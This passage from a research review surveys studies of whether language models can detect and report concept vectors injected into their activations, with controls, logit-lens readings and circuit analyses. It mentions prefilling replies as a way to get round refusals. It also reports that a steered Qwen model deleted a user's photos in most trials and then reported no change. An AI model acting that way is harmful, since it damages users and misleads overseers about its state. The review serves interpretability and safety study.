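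The post has a separate explanation for correct naming, which is that the vector is still active after the model says yes and makes the concept's name a likely next word. A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection* replied that this cannot happen in their experiments, which stop the injection before the model answers, and that continuing to inject during the answer also creates much of the noise behind the post's results. Lederman and Mahowald's third experiment partly supports the researcher's response. When they injected the concept at layers 20 to 40, stopping the injection early did not significantly reduce mentions of it. But the altered activations from the prompt remain in the model's cache, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that these can affect an answer without the model recognising them as unusual.

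### Finding the place and strength of an injection

Researchers can avoid both problems by asking questions that do not have a yes-or-no answer. In the first version of their study, Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong. The model was correct 70% of the time in the best of many settings, compared with 25% for guessing, but its average over all settings was only 18.3%. When they injected two concepts at once, the model never named both.

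The revised version uses comparisons instead. In one test, the model reads ten ordinary sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", while the researchers inject a concept into the tokens of one of them. The prompt contains the start of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only has to supply a number. In the other test, the researchers inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask which injection is stronger. They then swap the strengths, so a preference for the first or second sentence cancels out.

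A push towards answering "yes" cannot help with either test, and general uncertainty should move the model's accuracy towards chance. Llama 3.1 8B still found the right sentence up to 88% of the time and chose the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It succeeded only for injections at early layers, and its accuracy at finding the sentence fell to chance or below for injections at layers 11 to 20.

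Hahami and colleagues (2026) ran the tests on six models with 1,000 concept vectors. When the models had to pick which of five sentences contained the injection, where guessing gives 20%, the best accuracy was no better than chance for Llama 1B, about 65% for Llama 3B and about 88% for Llama 8B. The Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters identified the stronger injection of an abstract concept about 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. Models with 2 to 3 billion parameters can therefore partly identify an injection's location or strength, though they are far smaller than the models in which detection has passed the yes-bias controls.

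However, these results again come from the best settings. Averaged over layers and strengths, Llama 8B picked the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It got 44.1% of strength comparisons right, below the 50% expected by chance. The ability exists in some conditions but would be a poor general-purpose way to detect injections. The prompts also tell the model that there is an injection, so the tests do not show that it would notice one without being told.

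The model may find the sentence with the same attention mechanism it uses for ordinary text. When the researchers injected a concept at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most to the altered sentence. Later layers gradually turned this into an answer while the disturbance faded, which would explain why late injections failed. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the model uses general-purpose mechanisms rather than a circuit specialised for introspection.

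A further control shows that the models respond to something in the altered activations that an out-of-place word alone does not produce. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B could tell which of ten positions had received an injection, without having to name the concept. Each injection was proportional to the length of the activation vector at its position, so a given strength meant the same relative change everywhere. All three models found the right position more often than the 10% expected from guessing, even when the experimenters shuffled the position labels. When the experimenters instead replaced the token at one position with the concept's name and injected nothing, the models' accuracy was low.

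## Telling an injected concept from text in the prompt

A model that notices an injected concept might still mistake it for something it has read, because researchers make concept vectors from activations that text has caused. Lindsey's vector for "bread" came from the prompt "Tell me about bread." When he adds it while a model reads some other sentence, the model's activations become more like those of a model reading about bread. The model could then name the concept correctly while reporting what it took the text to mean, rather than anything it had registered about its own processing. Claude's reply about "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" suggests that this confusion does happen, at least after strong injections.

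A model might also make the reverse mistake and report an injection when only the words in the prompt pushed it towards a concept. Lindsey tested whether Claude models confuse injected concepts with text, and Singh and colleagues tested whether open models mistake the effects of text for an injection.

### Naming the concept and copying the sentence

In his second experiment, Lindsey showed the model an everyday sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and injected an unrelated concept into the tokens of that sentence only. In one run, he asked the model what word it thought about when it read the sentence. In a separate run with the same injection, he asked it to repeat the sentence. Both prompts ended with "Answer immediately."

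A model that mistook "bread" for part of the text should have trouble copying the sentence. If the injection had no effect, the model should copy the sentence correctly but think of a word that suits it, such as "frame". To pass both tests, the model has to name something close to bread in one run and copy the sentence without adding bread in the other.

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentence and concept, and injected the concepts at strengths from 1 to 16. A copy counted as correct only if the reply contained the sentence word for word. To score the "thought", he gave Claude Sonnet 4 the model's reply and a list of ten words, one of them the injected concept, and asked which word was most related to the reply. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

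All nine Claude models passed both tests on well over 10% of the pairs, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded at intermediate strengths, and its best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, was also the best for detecting injections. These results again come from each model's best layer and strength, so 10% is too low a baseline for chance. If a model only guessed, the best of 50 independent settings would typically reach about 20% by luck. This matters more for the weaker models than for Opus.

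The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Lindsey observed informally that the Opus models did much worse without "Answer immediately", so he treats the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is. He cut replies off after five tokens, which may explain part of the drop. If he kept that limit when he removed the instruction, a model that began with "When I read this line" would have been cut off before it named anything.

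Lindsey doesn't find the success very surprising. Attention heads in early layers could copy the words of the sentence, while heads in later layers pick up the more abstract content that the injection has changed. An injection two thirds of the way through the model leaves the early layers unchanged, so the copying heads would still have access to the original words. The two kinds of information could also be in the same layers but in different directions. On either account, the model has to connect the phrase "what word you think about" with the right set of heads, and models make similar choices in many ordinary tasks. Lindsey suggests they may have learned to make this one by predicting what characters in their training text would say about their own thoughts.

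The experiment shows that an injection need not overwrite the model's reading of the text. It provides less evidence about whether the model can tell the injected concept from the text, because the questions come in separate runs. The model never has to report both that it is thinking of bread and that the line does not mention bread. It could also name the concept simply because the injection makes it more likely to say the word, as in Lindsey's thought experiment about "love". A harder test would ask whether the line mentioned bread, and include some lines that do. A model that keeps injected concepts apart from text should answer yes only when the word is there.

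### Words put in the model's mouth

Some software lets a user write part of the assistant's reply, and the model continues the conversation as if it had written those words itself. This is called prefilling. People use it to get round refusals, for instance by starting the reply with "Certainly", and developers train models to notice and resist it.

In his third experiment, Lindsey again gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word it brought to mind. But this time he filled in the models' answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually replied that it was an accident.

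They could reach this answer in two ways. A model might reread the sentence and work out whether it would have said "bread". Or it might use what it had computed before the answer appeared, including its prediction of the next word, which is still in the cache. Lindsey calls these earlier predictions the model's "intentions". Without interference, both methods give the same reply, so he used an injection to separate them. He added the vector for "bread" over the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled answer, and left the text unchanged. A model relying on the text alone should still disown the word, while one relying on its earlier activations might now accept "bread" as its own.

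At the right layers and strengths, the models disowned the word less often. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in many of the others. Lindsey ran three checks on Opus 4.1:

- Injecting a random other concept over the sentence tested whether any disturbance would do. The matching concept reduced denials by more.
- Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, during the question about the accident, had no similar effect. A push towards "bread" at the moment of answering is therefore not enough, and the concept has to be present before the word appears.
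- Asking the model to repeat the sentence under the same injection tested whether the injection had simply changed what the model read.

The effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. Injecting it at the layer two thirds of the way through, which had worked best for detecting and naming injected concepts, had no effect, even though this experiment opened with the same prompt as the naming test. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models introspect through several narrow mechanisms rather than a single faculty.

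When a model accepted the word, it invented a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case the reason was plausible and the model stood by it. In the "bread" example, the model called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it, but Lindsey did not count this as a denial. These explanations resemble those of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, who gave sensible reasons for a choice that had another cause.

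The experiment is good evidence that the model's verdict depends on earlier activations as well as on the visible words, but weaker evidence that those activations record an intention. Lindsey injected the concept into the activations at the sentence's tokens, whereas the model settles on its answer at the token just before the reply. The model might look back at the sentence, read it as related to bread because of the injection, and make a fresh judgement that "bread" was a fitting response, without consulting any plan. The model's ability to copy the sentence shows that the words survived, but not that their meaning did. Lindsey acknowledges that the model could be drawing on anything between the raw text and a late prediction of its answer.

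One way to test whether the model's answer depends on its plan would be to keep the injection over the sentence but restore the normal activations at the token before the reply. The plan would then be the same as without the injection, perhaps to say "frame", but the model's reading of the sentence would still be altered. If the answer depends on the plan, the model should again deny that it meant to say "bread".

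Lindsey suggests that some attention heads may compare the word in the reply with the word that earlier activations had predicted. This comparison would be useful in training, since how predictable a text has been so far helps a model predict what comes next. It could also help explain why models sometimes recognise their own writing, though the evidence for that ability is mixed. According to Lindsey, Panickssery and colleagues found some ability of this kind, but Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly picked the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it.

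A model could compare a word with a prediction without representing the prediction as its own. It might register only that the word was surprising, which could also be enough to detect an injected concept.

### A prompt that pushes towards a concept

In Lindsey's main detection experiment, each trial is either normal or has an injection. Singh and colleagues point out that the statements "someone changed my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are then true on exactly the same trials. A model that detects only that its state is unusual would therefore get the same score as one that detects the change to its activations.

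They therefore added trials in which the prompt tries to fix the model's attention on a concept and nothing is injected. The prompt contains lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" and "The key to happiness is sushi". Singh and colleagues used 32 concepts, including Zurich, patience and football. The two explanations make different predictions about these trials:

| What happens on the trial | Answer from a detector of injections | Answer from a detector of anything unusual |
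|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No injection | No injection |
| A concept is injected | Injection | Injection |
| The prompt pushes a concept | No injection | Injection |

Singh and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They made the concept vectors much as Lindsey did and injected them over the last line of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?" The model had to begin its reply with an option's number, so it could not infer the answer from text it had already written. For most models, they stopped the injection before the reply, because steering the reply as well made it unintelligible. Gemma 3 27B was an exception because injecting into the prompt alone had no reliable effect on it.

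Singh and colleagues tried many layers and strengths and reported the settings at which each model was most accurate. For Llama 3.1 70B, they tried ten layers and five strengths. They collected 500 replies per concept for the prompt manipulations and 500 across all concepts for each combination of layer and strength. They also varied the order of the options because it often affected the answer.

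In one test, Singh and colleagues gave models only two options, an injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B could tell injection trials from normal ones under both wordings of the prompt, Gemma 3 27B could only when the prompt took the form of a conversation, and Qwen2.5 72B couldn't under either. However, the models often called the prompt manipulations injections too, as they would if they were detecting anything unusual.

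In the other test, the prompt explained that the researcher would inject a thought on a third of the trials, manipulate the prompt on another third and do nothing on the rest. With these three options, Llama 3.1 70B's answers were close to chance, and some models favoured one option. When the prompt was a conversation, Llama 3.1 70B did somewhat better, but it mistook injections for prompt manipulations about as often as it identified them correctly. None of the models that had passed the two-option test could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

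Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success at detecting injections probably reflects a general sensitivity to anomalies. The two-option results support this well, but the results with three options are harder to read. If all three kinds of trial are equally common, some simple strategies would give these shares of correct answers:

| Strategy | Normal | Injection | Prompt manipulation | Overall |
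|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Always answer that nothing happened | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Detect anything unusual, then guess its source | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Read the prompt, ignore the activations | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Read the prompt and detect anything unusual | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that detects only that something is unusual should score about 67%, because it would still recognise the normal trials. Llama scored near chance under the original wording, so the anomaly explanation doesn't predict those answers either. The longer instructions may have confused the model. If a model favours one option, its answers also reveal little about what it can detect. Llama's answers to the conversational prompt fit the anomaly explanation best, since it seemed to detect that something had happened but not identify what.

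The table also shows that the models failed a task they could partly have solved by reading the prompt. The sentences about sushi are in the prompt, so an outsider without access to the activations could label every manipulated prompt correctly. A model that combined this reading with a crude detector of unusual activations would get everything right without representing its own states as such. A perfect score would therefore not have shown introspection in the strong sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind, as they acknowledge. They add that only evidence about a model's mechanisms could settle the matter.

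### Whether noticing something unusual is enough

Lindsey could accept the anomaly explanation without giving up his conclusion. He requires a model to register something about its state before reporting it, but he allows that this may be just one property of an injected thought, such as its being unusual in the context. He even proposes an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism. It would need to be fairly sophisticated, because what counts as normal changes with the prompt. Claude detects some concepts much more often than others, so Lindsey thinks the detector may cover only certain directions in activation space.

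On this functional view, the new control shows how a model detects an injection, not that it fails to detect one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise use functional definitions, but they object to the stronger reading that phrases like "introspective awareness" encourage.

The disagreement is then about what the alarm represents. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an online essay, holds that introspection involves representations with explicitly mental content, so someone who introspects considers their own mental states rather than the things in the world those states concern. A signal that means "my processing is strange" might meet this requirement, but one that means "this text is strange" would not. *Introspection in LLMs*, an essay that also proposes a functional definition, requires the system to represent itself as having some attitude towards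 one of its cognitive states. A bare alarm doesn't represent the system, so it would not qualify, even though the definition doesn't mention consciousness.

There is some reason to expect the mechanism that detects injected concepts to respond to strange text as well. Models do not encounter injections in training, but they often encounter odd and manipulative text. If the mechanism developed to handle such text, a prompt with insistent references to sushi should also trigger it.

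But the models may not be sensitive to every kind of disturbance. The open models that could find which of ten positions had received an injection, including Llama 3.1 8B, did badly when the experimenters put an out-of-place word there instead. This result is compatible with that of Singh and colleagues, because a single odd word is a much milder disturbance than a page of demands to talk about sushi.

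It is also debatable whether reporting an injection on a manipulated trial counts against a model's self-monitoring. By Singh and colleagues' own standard, a representation of abnormal processing should respond to more than one kind of abnormality, and a prompt that makes a model fixate on sushi arguably causes abnormal processing. A model that noticed this could only report an injection, which would be false, or report none, which would leave out what it had noticed, so "injection" may have been the closest available description.

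The two designs therefore test different abilities. Lindsey tests whether a model notices an unexpected concept, while the three-option test measures whether it can tell where the concept came from. People often manage one without the other. Someone with a tune in their head can report it accurately without knowing whether they heard it in a shop that morning or it came to mind on its own. We would not usually say this person lacks access to their own thoughts, though we would not trust their account of the cause.

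The source of a concept matters a great deal if the purpose is to detect tampering. A detector that confuses an injection with a pushy prompt would raise constant false alarms in ordinary use, where pushy prompts are common. Singh and colleagues concede that some prompt can probably always produce activations similar to those that follow an injection, so the confusion may be impossible to remove entirely. In such a case the activations alone would not reveal the source, and the model would have to check whether the text explains why it is thinking about the concept.

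In its reply about "constellations", Opus 4.1 described a check like this. It wrote that the thought seemed artificial because nothing in the conversation gave it a reason to think about stars. The model may have invented that explanation, but a researcher could test it by injecting "constellations" during a conversation about astronomy and during one about tax returns. If the model compares its state with the text, it should detect the injection less often in the astronomy conversation, even when the injection changes its activations by the same amount in both.

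Singh and colleagues could not run their control on the Claude models whose results they question. Their results on open models are a poor guide to how Claude models would do, since detection rates differ widely even among Claude models. Lindsey's copying experiment doesn't settle the question either, because Claude never has to choose whether a concept came from an injection or from the prompt. But the manipulated prompts and the normal trials don't require access to the weights, so anyone who can use a Claude model could check whether a few insistent lines about sushi are enough to make it report an injected thought. If they are, Claude's record of no false positives in 100 control trials would show only that it doesn't report injected thoughts when the prompt is ordinary.

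## Signals inside the model that do not reach its answer

The tests described so far count a "no" after an injection as a miss, even though the model may have registered the injection at some earlier stage. Researchers with access to the weights can check for this by examining the activations of earlier layers and the probabilities behind the answer, which can shift without changing the most likely word.

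### Asking after the injection has ended

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether models can detect injected concepts, mainly using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They made vectors for nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. They added a vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model read an opening message and a prefilled reply, and the model cached its internal states as usual. They then removed the vector and asked, "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" They prefilled the answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

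This design excludes two explanations. The model produced no text during the injection, so it could not infer the injection from its own odd wording. Because the vector was removed before the model read the question, it could not directly push the answer towards "yes" or the concept's name. Any difference between injected and normal runs had to come from the cached states.

By default, the injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without it and 0.3% with it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added to the opening message a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

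The document increased the injection's effect on the model's answer, and did not just make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. Without the injection, the model firmly answered "no" whether or not it had the document. The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 without the document and by about 80 with it. These figures are averages over concepts, so 39.9% could reflect a moderate shift for every concept or a near-certain "yes" for a few.

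The injection shifted the answers to clear factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is evidence against a general yes-bias. Answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injected thoughts. Some of the effect may therefore come from the injection making the model less certain. The size of the disturbance explains little of the effect, since random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors under the same prompts.

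### The fading of "yes" in the last layers

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the logit lens showed a difference between injected and normal runs starting around layer 48, well after the last injected layer. The difference peaked at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. It then fell sharply over the last two or three layers.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where a model had received an injection but coherently denied it, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without an injection. The ratio dropped again in the late layers. On unrelated questions whose answer is no, injections mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged, so a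 general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the rise.

The direction of this effect is clearer than its size. An appendix to the same paper gives the increase as a factor of a million to a trillion. Even a large increase can still leave "yes" less likely than "no". If the ratio of "yes" to "no" is normally 1 to 100,000, multiplying it by 1,000 still leaves "no" a hundred times as likely as "yes".

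Both teams describe the late drop as suppression or attenuation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but tested none of them. Post-training may teach models not to claim unusual abilities, the original training text may make such claims look unlikely, or models may default to a cautious "no" when a question is unfamiliar. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a default "no" to a circuit in Gemma 3 27B, but whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has the same circuit is unknown.

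The term "suppression" implies that later layers overrode an answer the model had already settled on. The logit lens can't show this, because it applies the model's final output step to activations that the remaining layers have yet to process. Those layers might just as well be combining a weak "yes" with other evidence, as they would for any question. To show suppression, researchers would have to disable whatever lowers the "yes" and check that the model then reports more of the real injections without also producing more false reports.

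### How much the model retains about the concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model's later activations contained information about which concept they had injected. They showed the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in an order that changed between trials, and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the answer was a digit, a greater tendency to write "death" would not by itself produce the right reply.

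The score for the guesses was mutual information, which here measures how much a guess reveals about the injected concept. With nine equally common concepts, perfect guesses would score $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. A model that always chose "programming" would score 0, despite being right whenever the concept was programming. The best result was 1.66 bits. A model that always identified which of three equal groups the concept belonged to, but guessed at random within the group, would score 1.58 bits.

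The 1.66 bits were measured with the best of 24 prompts, using the logit lens at layer 62 rather than the model's output. Under that prompt, the readout was correct for programming in 99.9% of cases, death in 89% and truth in 86%, but never for cats or bread. With the main test's accurate description of the injection, the score was 0.61 bits without the document about introspection and 1.05 bits with it. With the document, the readout gave programming 43% of the time on average across all nine concepts, which suggests that programming was a default guess, perhaps because this version of Qwen specialises in code.

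Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept persists, but argue that this doesn't show the model recognises it. If the cached states still resemble those of a text about death, "death" may simply be the word in the list that fits them best. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found that concept recovery was best under a prompt where the model detected injections no better than chance, so an injected concept can evidently be recoverable without making the model any better at reporting that an injection took place.

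### Results that depend on the wording

The 24 prompts combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of background text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by averaging the probability of "yes" after an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%. Some results fit poorly with the idea that the document teaches the model how to introspect.

In one version, the researchers told the model only that they would make a concept more salient, then asked, "Does some concept seem particularly salient to you right now?" Accuracy was 68% without any background text and 84% with "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Filler of the same length had little effect when the prompt described the injection accurately. The researchers injected the concept throughout the background text, so the filler may have helped by giving the injection more tokens to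 alter. The vague question is also easier to answer without self-monitoring, since a model disposed to talk about truth can name it as the salient concept without detecting the injection.

In another version, the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights towards a concept. Results were broadly similar to those for the accurate description, and with the document about introspection the false description did better, at 84% compared with 70%. The model's "yes" therefore shows no sign of depending on what kind of change the researchers had made.

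The document's effect also varied between models. These are the accuracies when the prompt described the injection correctly:

| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document raised Llama's false positive rate to 97%. Llama's accuracy of 37.9% implies that it answered "yes" only about 73% of the time after an injection. Injections therefore made a "yes" less likely, which does not look like detection. This would happen if the document biased Llama towards "yes" and the injection weakened that bias. Qwen2.5 72B did well with every document, although Singh and colleagues had found no detection in that model with their prompts.

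### A null result in eight open models

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found no useful ability to report changes to their own computation. He gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered its activations at one layer, and asked it whether its computation had changed. He zeroed, scaled, added noise to or replaced the activations, rather than injecting concept vectors. He compared these runs with sham runs, which followed the same procedure but altered nothing.

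The models' answers did not separate the two. Across all eight models, the pooled $d'$ was 0.000 over 508 pairs of runs. Ferrara's main figure, an AUROC of about 0.5007, comes from 11,216 pairs in only two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. He calculates that their answers could beat guessing by at most 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. A broader test on three models also altered attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features, at depths from layer 8 to layer 31. It gave a $d'$ of 0.022, with an interval that reached zero.

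The narrow bound is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two models hardly varied their answers. In the eight-model test, Qwen2.5 7B said on every usable trial, real or sham, that nothing had changed. Mistral reported a change on 95% of real trials and 90% of shams. Collecting more answers like these makes the estimate more precise but reveals nothing new about the model. The result also depends on how replies that did not follow the required format are scored. When Ferrara counted them as showing no evidence of detection instead of excluding them, the $d'$ in the larger test fell from 0.004 to −0.122. Neither value suggests detection, but they differ by much more than the uncertainty he reports for either one.

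Probes in the same two models did detect the intervention. They correctly classified 46 of 48 held-out cases in Qwen (95.8%) and 36 of 48 in Mistral (75.0%), and probes at later layers made no errors. A version of Qwen fine-tuned to report one type of intervention also passed the test, so the test can detect accurate reports.

Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from the internal state to the verbal report. But a probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. The untrained models may not have computed anything equivalent to "my activations have changed", in which case they had no such conclusion to report. The logit-lens results are stronger evidence of a blocked report, because they show a rise in "yes" itself.

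Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.62 after a real intervention and 0.86 after a sham. Confidence alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647, though this estimate is somewhat inflated because it was the largest of eight. The intervention might also have disrupted the model's processing in a way that lowered its confidence in any answer, not just this one. Asking the model to rate its confidence in an unrelated fact under the same intervention would test this.

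Some disturbances did change the models' answers. Phi-4, a model from Microsoft, reported a change on 58% of trials with a random vector but on only 30% of trials with the intended intervention, which its reports did not distinguish from shams. GLM-4 9B showed a similar gap, at 38% and 7%. The null result therefore applies to Ferrara's intended interventions, not to every way of altering these models.

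### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a "pain" direction to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they did neutral tasks. Afterwards he asked the models whether anything had changed and offered a choice of pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. Other researchers had found the direction by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. "Pain" is a label for the direction, and the experiment does not test whether a model feels anything.

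The steered model's answer might reveal the injection, so Ferrara asked each question twice about the same transcript, once with the vector still applied to the task and the model's answer, and once with no vector. Only a difference between the model's responses in these two conditions could show that it had used its internal state.

The models almost never named pain. Qwen2.5 32B did so in none of 2,880 trials. Among the smaller models, only Llama named it, and only with one combination of wording and strength, in 4 of 120 trials with the vector and 3 of 120 from the text alone. Post-training might have taught the models to deny having feelings, so Ferrara also tested versions of the Qwen models whose training had removed such denials. The 7B version often reported a pattern with no emotional character, but it also did so after sham trials.

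Keeping the vector active during the question made little difference at moderate strength, where no model named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At high strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages when asked to judge the tone of someone else's writing. The vector was affecting Llama's judgements of emotion in general, which could have looked like self-monitoring if the test had not included the question about tone.

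Labelling this vector "pain" may make the models look slightly worse than they are. When Llama completed prompts ending in "I feel:" while steered with it, it often wrote about guilt and worthlessness and never used a word for physical pain. "Sadness" might be a fair label, and unsteered Qwen models often chose it when reading the steered answers. But at moderate strength, the models mostly answered that nothing had changed, which is wrong under either label.

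At the last token before the report, probes inside the models told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% when the altered text was the only clue. In Llama, a probe at the final layer still separated seven conditions almost perfectly. But injecting pain did not change the score for the option "pain", whereas injecting joy or the ocean raised the score for the matching option. The information about pain therefore reached Llama's final layer in a form that a probe could read but that had no effect on the score for "pain".

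The vector also affected what the models did. When Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deleted a user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain vector, 29% under a sadness vector and none without steering. In a related task, the choices depended heavily on which button the prompt described first, so the vector may partly push the model towards the first option. The model chose a harmful button in 373 trials of that task under the pain vector, and it never reported pain or any other change afterwards.

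### Why the results differ

The positive and negative findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the researchers scored different things. For a plain yes-or-no answer, the AUROC depends only on the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H - F}{2}$$

If Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's answers followed its default probabilities of 0.3% and 0.2%, its AUROC would be 0.5005, close to the figure Ferrara reports. With the document about introspection, it would be about 0.70. Ferrara also ran his models at a temperature of 0, so they would still answer "no" every time if the probability of "yes" rose from 1% to 40%.

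Reading the probabilities does not always reveal a hidden signal. Ferrara read them for the smaller models in the pain study. In Qwen2.5 7B, injections of joy, calm, the ocean and music often raised the probability of the matching option more than that of any other, but injections of pain and sadness never did so reliably. The type of vector injected evidently matters too. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector for broadly misaligned behaviour instead of a concept, the probability of "yes" to questions about the injection rose by an average of only 2 points, compared with 16.6 points for unrelated questions without a clear answer.

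Size could explain why models with fewer than 15 billion parameters did badly in the masked-introspection tests, but not why Qwen2.5 32B failed to report pain, since Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the same size and from the same family. The interventions also differed in how many layers they changed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their vectors at 22 layers at once, while the main tests of pain used a single layer. The strengths of the interventions are hard to compare because the studies state them in different units. None of the prompts in the pain study explained how a model might read its earlier states, although such an explanation had produced most of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

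Running both designs on one of these 32B models would separate some of these causes. Researchers could inject "truth" and the pain direction at the same layers and relative strength, with and without the document, and record the answers and the probability of "yes". If the document let the model detect "truth" but not the pain direction, the content of the injection would probably explain why the model didn't report pain. If the document let it detect both, the null result for pain in the larger model would probably come from the prompt and the scoring.

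## Circuit studies: how an injection becomes a report

Tests of a model's answers can show that its report depends on an injection, but not what happens in the layers between the two. To find out, researchers change individual components while the model runs and check whether the report changes.

### The mechanisms Lindsey proposed

Lindsey did not search for the mechanisms behind his results, but he sketched how the simplest ones might work. If normal activations were the same for every prompt, the anomaly detector he proposed could be a single MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Each neuron would check one direction for unusual activity. Normal activations vary with the prompt, so the real mechanism must be more complicated.

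"Concordance heads", which might check a prefilled word against an earlier prediction, could do so through ordinary attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most where the two match best. If the query represented the prefilled word and the key represented the word the model had predicted, a poor match would indicate that the prefilled word was unintended.

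### Why one "yes" direction is not enough

An even simpler explanation, which requires no detector, is that some concept vectors happen to point partly in a direction that makes the model say yes. The model would then appear to detect those concepts and miss the others. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B by injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection on at least 32% of trials for 242 of the concepts and less often for the other 258. The detection rate was 97% for "trees", for example, and 0% for "monuments".

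Macar and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the rarely detected concepts from that of the easily detected ones. If $d$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, any concept vector $v$ splits into a part along $d$ and a remainder $r$:

$$v = (v \cdot d)\,d + r$$

They then swapped one part at a time between concepts from the two groups. If only $d$ mattered, swapping the part along $d$ would reverse the detection rates, and swapping the remainder would leave them unchanged.

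| Concepts | Original detection rate | Part along $d$ exchanged | Remainder exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts mattered about equally. This doesn't fully settle the question, because the true "yes" direction could lie at an angle to $d$, in which case each part would contain some of it.

Macar and colleagues tested whether the reports could be explained by a single direction that pushes the model towards "yes". They subtracted one concept vector from another, injected the difference, and then injected its opposite. Such a direction would push the model towards "yes" in one case and away from it in the other, so at most one of the two injections should produce a report. Both injections produced reports for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected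 concepts. This fits Lindsey's observation that Claude reported injections about as often when he subtracted a concept vector as when he added it.

Macar and colleagues also found three directions, at right angles to one another and to $d$, that each triggered reports when injected alone. The reports depended on injection strength differently for each direction. This is hard to explain with one shared direction, although a single direction could still explain the pairs if the model responded to movement either way along it.

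A linear formula based on the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in detection rates, while one based on 4,500 features from later layers explained 62.4%. The later layers therefore seem to do more than measure how far the vector points in some direction. The length of the concept vectors also did not explain which ones the model detected, which is evidence against a simple rule based on length.

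### Weakening the default "no"

To find the parts of Gemma that matter for detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each layer's MLP with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That layer's MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its output from an injected run into an ordinary one. Removing whole attention layers had little effect.

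They then examined the MLPs with transcoders, which are separately trained models that reproduce an MLP's output using a large set of features, each active on only some inputs. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the final scores towards "No" rather than "Yes", and called the top 200 "gate" features. Many of these are normally active just before or during a negative answer. The top-ranked gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls whether they add or subtract a concept vector.

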